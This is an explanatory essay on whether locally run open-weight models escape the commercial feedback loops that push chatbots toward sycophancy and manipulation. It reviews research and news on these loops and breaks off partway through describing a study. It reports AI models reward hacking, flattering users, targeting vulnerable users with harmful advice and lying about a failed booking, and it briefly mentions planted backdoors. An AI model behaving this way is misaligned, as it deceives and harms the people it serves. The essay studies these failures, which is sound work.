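# Do locally run open models reduce the risk of manipulative optimization, or move it elsewhere?

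## Manipulative optimization and the choice to run a model yourself

Manipulative optimization means adjusting an AI model toward a measured goal in a way that rewards influencing people by exploiting or bypassing their judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. The worry mostly concerns chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to generate replies. Most people use a chatbot as a hosted service, reaching a model on a company's servers over the internet. But some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone with a reasonably good computer can download such an open-weight model and run it at home without an account or an internet connection. Some people hope that running a model themselves also lets them avoid whatever commercial pressure shapes the hosted product.

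Suppose, for example, that a company tracks how often people return to its chatbot and keeps whichever version brings them back more. Return visits are an engagement metric, a measure of use like conversation length or daily active users. Better answers increase return visits, but so do flattery and making people feel guilty about leaving. A company that selects on this metric alone can't tell these causes apart, so it will sometimes choose a version that flatters users.

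### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of force. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Treating manipulation as hidden influence leaves out guilt trips, whose targets usually know exactly what is going on. Trickery covers gaslighting but not nagging. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

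AI researchers tend to define manipulation more narrowly. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons a person can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the evidence would count as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by a large group of experts, draws a similar line and warns that researchers dispute where it falls.

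"Deliberately" is an awkward word here because a training process does not deliberate. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) handle this by treating incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate questions. On their account, a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise its reward during training. They draw this as a causal diagram in which the system's action changes a person, whose behaviour then affects the reward. Where such a path exists, training can find it without anyone having planned it. For example, a video recommender rewarded for engagement might steer viewers into a very long series because people who have already spent hours on something tend to carry on.

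An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee manipulation, because the system may lack the data or the influence over people to act on it. A model can also manipulate without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative passages in the human writing it learned from.

### Why sycophancy stands in for manipulation

Many measurements concern sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant. Much of the reason is that a researcher can test for sycophancy with only a list of prompts and a way to score the replies, while finding out whether a chatbot has manipulated anyone requires human participants. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in three countries to study a single model. They recorded participants' beliefs before and after a conversation and then tested whether participants would act on those beliefs, including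 with money.

The other reason is commercial. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for manipulative design, using categories derived mainly from the incentives of a subscription business. These include sycophancy and "user retention", in which a chatbot cultivates a friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what it is.

Sycophancy is a proxy for manipulation, though, and isn't always manipulative. Someone who has just lost a parent may reasonably want comfort before advice, and Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, acknowledge that validation and softened criticism are sometimes appropriate. A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be updating rationally on a good argument, and *BASIL* (2025) raises this possibility as an objection to the usual tests. Batzner, Stocker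 and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that researchers have not studied how people perceive replies classed as sycophantic.

Klem and Peters use one test that is harder to explain away. They take a quarrel from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault, and present it to the model twice, once from each side. If the model clears both parties, its verdicts are inconsistent, and the most likely explanation is that it favours whoever is asking. But the test does not show how the model's replies affect readers. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's replies did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

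*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores 15 manipulation strategies, found something similar in simulated conversations. Sycophantic feedback was among the three most frequent strategies across 13 models, but it was less strongly associated with lower user resistance (a correlation of −0.33) than emotional blackmail, which was rare (−0.81). Another model played the user, so the results are weak evidence about real people. They do suggest that the strategy researchers find most easily is not the most effective one.

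### From training run to chat window

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the three main stages in which developers build a chatbot's model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous corpus. It can then continue a document but is poorly suited to answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it to imitate selected example answers. In preference alignment, the developer trains it toward answers that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer. Raters compare pairs of replies, and in one common method the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how well a new answer will score and can grade far more replies than people could read.

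Training produces a file of weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Talking to a model does not change these numbers. Changing them takes further training, which anyone with the file can do. The modified model is called a fine-tune, and its maker can share it in turn.

People who have the file can also shrink it by quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 7.2 billion weights takes about 14.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.6 gigabytes at four bits. *MITRA* (2026), an assistant for physics collaborations, uses a four-bit model with 7.2 billion weights to fit on local servers whose graphics cards have 15 gigabytes of memory.

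A chatbot includes a model's weights and the software and instructions around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The operator, who deploys a model for others, also writes its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. Programmers can instead connect their own software to a hosted model through an API (application programming interface). The same question may get a different answer through the API than in the consumer app because, as Klem and Peters explain, consumer apps often add their own instructions, safety mechanisms, memory features and routing between models.

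### Open weights and who runs them

People often confuse "open" with "local", but "open" describes what a developer has released. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through that developer or its partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model, even if its training data and code are secret. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of the frontier models people call "open source" come without either. A fully open model includes the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025) explains that access to the data and the process lets outsiders recreate a model step by step and audit what went into it.

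A self-hosted or local model runs on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls.

Put together, the two choices give three cases. ChatGPT is a closed hosted service. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes open-weight models but also runs its own chatbot, and a person typing into that chatbot is using open weights hosted by a company. The third case is open weights run by the user. (A closed model on a user's own machine does not arise, since the weights never leave the developer.)

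Pressure toward manipulation can enter at five points. One of them is packaging, which covers everything between the published weights and a working program, including the quantized file, the template that formats a conversation for the model, and the software that runs the model.

| Where pressure can enter | Closed hosted service | Open weights, hosted by a company | Open weights, run by the user |
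|---|---|---|---|
| Developer training | The developer | The developer, which may also be the host | The developer, before the download |
| Later fine-tuning | The developer, or a business customer using its tools | The host, or the maker of the fine-tune it serves | The maker of the fine-tune the user picks, or the user |
| Packaging | The developer | The host | Whoever prepared the file and wrote the software; the user chooses among them |
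| Operator instructions | The developer in its own app; elsewhere, the business that built the app | The host in its own app; elsewhere, the business that built the app | The user, often starting from someone else's defaults |
| Live feedback (ratings, logs, engagement metrics) | The developer, and any business running its own app | The host, and any business running its own app | Nobody, unless the software collects it or the user does |

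People tend to forget the middle column, where a company runs an open model on its own server. The company still controls the instructions and the feedback, much as with a closed model, so someone who moves from ChatGPT to a website running an open model has mostly just changed operators. However, the user can switch to another host that serves the same model, and researchers can examine its weights.

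"The user" in the right-hand column may also be an institution. A physicist who queries an assistant on a collaboration's own servers did not write its system prompt, and someone else in the collaboration can read the logs. On a personal computer, the packaging comes from outside, through programs such as LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp. According to *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of such software, keeping a prompt confidential depends not only on running the model locally but also on how long the software retains data, what it writes to disk and how it separates client programs from one another. The study concerns privacy rather than influence, but software that lets conversations leave the computer could supply data for a feedback loop that the user believed was gone.

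### Who runs models locally, and why

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent account of local users. It studies r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for people who run models themselves. Members wanted privacy; one worked with therapy patients and could not send their data to a company. They wanted control because unannounced API updates had broken their work. They also liked the low running costs. One member estimated that a large batch job would cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API provider. Many also wanted fewer refusals and resented what they saw as paternalistic safety filters. Difficult installation and weaker performance discouraged people from using local models.

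The people in these discussions are enthusiasts, and the discussions end in January 2025. Nobody knows much about the wider population of users, because a local model needs no internet connection and its developer cannot see what people ask it, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains.

Lee and colleagues do not report escape from flattery or engagement design among the main motives for running models locally. People who run models at home have mostly been solving other problems, and have no particular reason to check for these. They may also be more exposed to flattery and engagement design than other users. In a survey by Zufferey and colleagues, which *PrivacySIM* (2026) draws on, people who ran their own LLMs reported sharing most kinds of personal data with chatbots more often than other users did. The *International AI Safety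 Report 2026* cites research suggesting that people who use AI in more personal ways are more likely to find its output persuasive. No one seems to have tested the two findings together.

### The case for self-hosting and the case against

The argument for self-hosting starts with who benefits from a model's behavior. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that a model has no motives of its own, and that we should examine the motives of developers and institutions instead. A company that judges itself by retention and perceived friendliness has a reason to discourage its model from disagreeing with users. Self-hosting removes much of that incentive, since nobody counts return visits to a model on a private laptop. Carroll and colleagues describe a causal path in which a model's reply changes a person and that change leads to a reward. The last step is missing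 when the model runs privately, because it receives no reward and nobody retrains its weights.

A provider also cannot change a model overnight once it is a file on the user's own disk. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o conspicuously flattering, the new version appeared in people's accounts automatically. *Can AI interview?* (2026) used local models partly because its AI interviewer had to behave identically from one participant to the next, and partly because hosted models may carry undisclosed system prompts. Because the file is fixed, anyone with the same weights can also look for a fault, publish it and try to train it out.

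The opposing argument is that self-hosting comes too late, because models can become sycophantic before they are released. Yang and colleagues tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, at successive stages of training. On all three of their benchmarks, the models had at least 85% of their final sycophancy score by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference alignment began. People who run these models themselves still get that sycophancy. The profit motive may also have influenced the training, because a company that publishes weights and also runs a chatbot has the same commercial reasons as its closed rivals to train an agreeable model.

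Running a model yourself can also mean relying on more people. A named company with a legal department runs a hosted service, whereas a model file on a laptop may have come from a developer, a stranger who fine-tuned it, and another stranger who quantized it, often without any standard quality check, as Lee and colleagues observed. Its provenance, the record of the base model, data, people and steps that produced it, may be incomplete or missing. Tse and colleagues warn that even well-meant fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training, and that a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Someone along the chain could also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

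Both arguments can be right, because the first is mainly about the bottom two rows of the table and the second about the top three. The dispute is over how much each row contributes to the problem. Yang and colleagues' result is evidence against the view that sycophancy comes mainly from users' thumbs-up ratings and would disappear without them. It does not settle the question for manipulation more broadly, because their benchmarks measure agreement and validation but not the retention tricks most closely tied to an engagement metric.

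## How a hosted service turns user reactions into model behaviour

Live feedback is the pressure a person most plausibly escapes by running a model at home. On a hosted service, people react to the chatbot by pressing a thumbs-up button, choosing between two replies or just coming back the next day. The company logs those reactions, uses them to produce or pick a new version of the model, and gives that version to everyone. People then react to the new version, and the process repeats.

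During training, the company can turn users' reactions into a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them on several signals, then updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Before launch, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. It compares the groups' thumbs-up rates, choices between replies and usage patterns. Launching the version that wins these tests can favour flattery even if the company never trains on the ratings.

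### How much the reactions count

A company that trains on reactions has to decide how much they count against everything else. In the simplest version,

R = R_primary + λ·R_feedback

R_primary is the score for what the company mainly wants, such as a correct and helpful answer. R_feedback is the reaction the company expects from the user, and λ (lambda) is the weight on that reaction.

In an invented example, someone asks whether a weak business plan is any good. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. When λ, the weight on feedback, is zero, the honest reply has the higher total. The totals are equal when 1.0 + 0.2λ = 0.7 + 0.9λ, so training favours the flattering reply once λ exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

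The threshold also depends on the primary reward. If that reward detected flattery less reliably and gave the flattering reply 0.9, the threshold would fall to about 0.14. So a company can make its chatbot more sycophantic without changing the weight on feedback, by weakening whatever was penalizing flattery.

Meta has published a real example of this trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would get a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying the weight on that prediction while keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed, and tested all three on real users.

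| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. People often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the model began saying goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. It is hard to predict from a metric what a model will learn. The team had chosen hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay with the product, but training on hearts produced a model that ended conversations early.

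Most of the other changes were in tone. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A cheerful tone isn't manipulation, but the reward model would have been a bad guide on its own because it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals. It also learned from very few people's behaviour, as users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages before the 28% increase and about 0.13% after it.

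Another Meta team made engagement its stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much the active users did so (depth). Most of the reward came from paid annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also used predictions of users' own behaviour, such as whether someone would write back within ten minutes, to help select training examples. It ran a week-long A/B test after each round, and seven of the eight versions deployed after launch raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

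The exception was version 12, which scored unusually well with the reward model but lowered depth by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against an imperfect predictor and set a limit for later versions. The limit protected the engagement metric, which is different from protecting users. Nie and colleagues also screened for unsafe content and made the characters much better at following instructions, and their results do not show that the characters manipulated anyone. However, the main qualities they tracked in replies, such as preachiness, needless refusals and emoji use, did not include manipulation or emotional dependence.

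### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's feedback loop failed publicly with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which the company released over April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

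The new version did more than pay compliments. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

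Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give much the same account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They add that people who got the winning version, which staff called HH, were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the main failure was launching despite a known problem, rather than lacking a test for it.

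By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries take this to include the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

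The episode shows that a hosted service can become noticeably more sycophantic in one update and that the change can reach hundreds of millions of people within two days. It is weaker evidence about the role of thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It is also consistent with the finding by Yang and colleagues that small open models acquire most of their sycophancy in supervised fine-tuning, since ratings can add to sycophancy that is already there.

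User preferences mattered to GPT-4o well beyond this update. ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model learned largely from head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. People liked the early versions that relied heavily on these signals more, but those versions did not do appreciably better on internal tests of science or reasoning.

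OpenAI also kept setting usage targets. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" in December to speed up improvements to ChatGPT and put off other work, including advertising. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had beaten its rivals, though a company can also raise daily use by giving better answers.

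### Singling out the people who can be manipulated

HH flattered almost everyone, so people noticed. A feedback loop can also produce a model that behaves well with most users and badly with a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in four settings. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

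| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
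| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made the test more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, but the model behaved the same way without those hints.

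Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. The fixes were also unreliable. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings but nudged people away from making them, which is harder to detect. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

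There are good reasons not to treat these results as a forecast. No real people took part, the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. Except in the runs with added safety data, training rewarded only user ratings. A company like OpenAI balances ratings against other signals, and judging by the formula, this balance matters a great deal. The experiment shows what a loop can produce when no other signal constrains it, but not how often commercial training comes close to that.

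Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an open-weight model, and Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Both Meta teams also started with Llama models that anyone could download. The licence made no difference because these models changed through repeated rounds of collecting reactions and retraining, which a company can run on open or closed weights.

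The experiment also bears on OpenAI's proposed remedy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the April update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, also faults short-term feedback. It argues that when short-term ratings reward affirmation, models come to endorse a belief where they should only comfort the person who holds it. But long-term satisfaction is still a user reaction that a model can influence. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as companies get better at training over longer conversations. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether this happens. Optimizing for longer-term satisfaction helps only if the company's measure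 is closer to how people are actually doing.

### What the business rewards

How a company earns money affects which user reactions it has reason to pursue. OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT and its models mainly through advertising, subscriptions and API usage fees.

Advertising is the newest of these. OpenAI began showing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, to adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and was showing ads in 83 countries (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). After the Cyber Monday sales, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays. That rate may reflect a seasonal peak, and it is small compared with the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI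 has projected for 2026 (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

How often people see ads depends on what they ask. For *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, the marketing company SE Ranking tested about 50,000 commercial prompts and found that roughly one ad in seven did not fit the topic. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports ads in 72% of replies to shopping-related prompts, such as those asking where to buy something.

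OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will label ads and keep them visually separate from the answers. It does not place ads near the topics of health, mental health or politics. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This does not rule out a target for daily users, since someone can visit every day for two minutes.

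There is some evidence that ChatGPT's ads are kept separate from its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an ad system that runs apart from the one that writes replies, although it uses its own language model to read the conversation and propose ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports SE Ranking data in which the advertiser was also a source for the answer in only 3.63% of ChatGPT ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. This low overlap makes crude favouritism unlikely, but it would not reveal a slight bias toward advertisers' products or toward buying things in general. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users cannot check for such a bias without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning. OpenAI's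 *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) says the company's measures of trust and overall experience had remained strong, but gives no figures.

Whether advertising rewards long conversations depends on how advertisers pay. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that they can pay OpenAI each time ChatGPT shows an ad or each time someone clicks on one. Payment per showing rewards more conversations of any kind that can carry ads, while payment per click rewards conversations that leave people ready to buy. By August 2026, most campaigns either paid per click or aimed at outcomes such as sales, which gave OpenAI more reason to steer purchases than to keep people chatting. Anthropic has avoided the issue for now by stating that its chatbot, Claude, will remain free of ads.

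A subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses. Longer conversations therefore add expense without adding revenue, whereas a cancellation loses revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) lists subscriber losses among OpenAI's continuing problems. Subscriptions give a company reason to make people attached to its chatbot, even if their conversations are short, and to turn free users into paying ones. In late 2025, only about 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for its Plus or Pro plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

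Usage fees give the provider the most direct incentive to increase volume, because API customers pay more when they use more. But most of those customers are developers and businesses who see the bill and can shorten the replies or change supplier. Their own apps may still profit from keeping users talking, in which case the incentive has moved to the app's operator.

A company that rewards heavier use can't treat that use as a sign that its product is good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use it more, so this does not prove that use caused harm.

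### Pressure against flattery

Companies also have reasons to avoid flattery. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because users found it absurd. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Embarrassment is a strong check when everyone gets the same silly compliments, but it would be much weaker against a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, because almost all of its users would have nothing to complain about.

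Lawsuits can draw attention to those few users. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries had identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Lawsuits make harm to a small minority expensive for the company, even when average satisfaction is high. Neither the suits nor the reported cases establish that the chatbot caused a crisis, let alone that user ratings caused its behaviour.

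Companies can also commit to published rules, but they need tests to enforce them. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford later found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

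Some users found GPT-5 cold and wanted the old behaviour back, so OpenAI let people choose a friendlier personality. According to Fortune (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026. That may have been about 100,000 people, and some of them protested. One wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering risks losing customers like these to rivals that offer what they miss.

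### What running the model yourself removes

People who run a model on their own computer leave this loop because they neither send the company their reactions nor receive its next update. Not receiving the update matters more, because one person's ratings barely affect a reward model that learns from millions of people. A ChatGPT user who keeps their conversations out of training still gets the model that everyone else's reactions have shaped. A company also cannot run A/B tests on local users or earn advertising or subscription income from their attention.

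This holds only if the software sends no telemetry (data about how people use it) and does not update the model automatically. A program that keeps every conversation private but automatically downloads each new version of the model would still deliver whatever behaviour other people's reactions had selected. The same happens more slowly when users choose to upgrade.

Even with both conditions met, the model still responds to praise and irritation within a conversation, since both are part of its input, but its weights don't change. A frozen model also keeps whatever behaviour an earlier feedback loop trained into it. If OpenAI had published the weights of HH on April 25, 2025, anyone who downloaded them could have kept running the model at home, and it would have been just as flattering after the rollback as before.

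## What the interface and the operator's instructions add to the same model

A company can change how a chatbot treats people without retraining the model. When a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI first responded by rewriting the system prompt. A consumer app combines the model with the company's additions, such as the system prompt and interface. People who download the weights get the model without those additions, which helps them only if the additions were making it behave worse.

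### Between the weights and the chat window

A message typed into a chatbot app usually passes through several pieces of software on its way to the model and back. The company's system prompt sets the tone and the rules. A memory feature saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to the input, so the model may have information about a user's divorce before the user mentions it in the current one. A router selects which of several models answers. Moderation software checks messages or replies and can block them.

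System prompts, routers and memory don't change the model's weights, but any of them can help or harm the user. A company that asks for warmth in its system prompt may get flattery as well. A router can protect people by sending sensitive conversations to a different model. OpenAI has announced that it may move such conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found no indication that this router operates when someone uses GPT-4o through the API. They also suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but they could not test this.

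The app and the API may also differ in less visible ways, because a developer can serve separately fine-tuned or quantized versions of a model through each under the same name.

### The same model in the app and through the API

Klem and Peters ran the largest direct comparison of responses from companies' APIs and their consumer apps. Between late April and mid-May 2026, they sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek both ways and collected 57,000 responses. They measured four kinds of social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image when the user deserves criticism.

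For the first three kinds, the prompts were 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum about personal quarrels, all by people the forum had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o scored each reply for validation (affirming the poster's feelings or behaviour), indirectness (softening criticism or advice) and framing (accepting the poster's description of the situation without challenge).

The fourth kind, moral sycophancy, means telling each side of the same quarrel that they are not at fault, so it can be measured without a judge. Klem and Peters used 1,000 quarrels in which the forum had decided that the poster was not at fault, such as one in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. The model was given each quarrel from both sides and had to answer only whether the person asking was at fault.

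The table gives the percentage of sycophantic results, first through the API and then in the app.

| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral sycophancy | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96.2 → 96.4 | 74.8 → 92.3 | 62.8 → 92.7 | 20.4 → 44.6 | 63.6 → 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 → 92.7 | 33.1 → 64.3 | 44.9 → 59.9 | 22.1 → 38.3 | 45.4 → 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.4 → 89.3 | 39.4 → 60.6 | 63.4 → 58.9 | 11.1 → 20.9 | 47.1 → 57.4 |
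| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7 → 89.8 | 40.3 → 45.9 | 62.0 → 63.1 | 82.3 → 43.0 | 68.3 → 60.5 |

The first three columns probably overstate how sycophantic the models are. In a sample of replies where two human annotators agreed, GPT-4o labeled 52% as uncritical of the user's framing, while the humans labeled 30%. For indirectness, the figures were 39% and 20%. The gap between app and API could still be about right if GPT-4o made the same mistakes on both. The moral sycophancy column is better evidence because it depends only on the model's own verdicts. In that column, the rate was roughly twice as high in the app as in the API for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 16 points higher for Claude.

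DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with a higher pooled rate through the API than in the app. This reversal comes entirely from one measure, how often the model cleared both sides in a quarrel, which it did in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43% in the app. The other three measures were slightly higher in the app. The difference does not appear to be due to chance, because three separate runs in the app gave almost identical results, and setting the API's randomness to zero widened the gap.

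Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's app may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, which consistent moral judgments support. But the same company built the API, so culture alone does not explain why only the app was more consistent. A different system prompt or model version could also produce the gap. The study cannot identify which feature of any app made the difference, but it does show that the product around a model often adds sycophancy and sometimes removes a lot of it.

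### Whether the API can stand in for weights at home

Klem and Peters did not run any model on their own hardware. An API comes closer to self-hosting than an app does, but the company still runs the model and may add instructions or filters that outsiders can't see. Outsiders can't check this for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because their weights are closed.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has open weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, links to the files and lists the model at 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. Few people could run it at home. According to Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, the version released in July takes up 167 gigabytes, about 11 times the memory of the graphics cards that the physicists' assistant MITRA runs on.

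Someone with the hardware could repeat the test on the downloaded weights to separate the model's behavior from the effects of DeepSeek's service. If the weights behave as the API did, a person who left DeepSeek's app to escape sycophancy would get a model that is about twice as likely as the app to tell both sides of a quarrel that they are not at fault. That would mean the app had been reducing a tendency in the weights.

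Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o in longer conversations. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through ChatGPT and through API endpoints that OpenAI offers developers who want the models used in ChatGPT. Another language model played a trusting user who was, for example, becoming manic or exploring a conspiracy theory. Each of the 56 conversations ran for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded every reply on whether it showed each of eight behaviours and how strongly.

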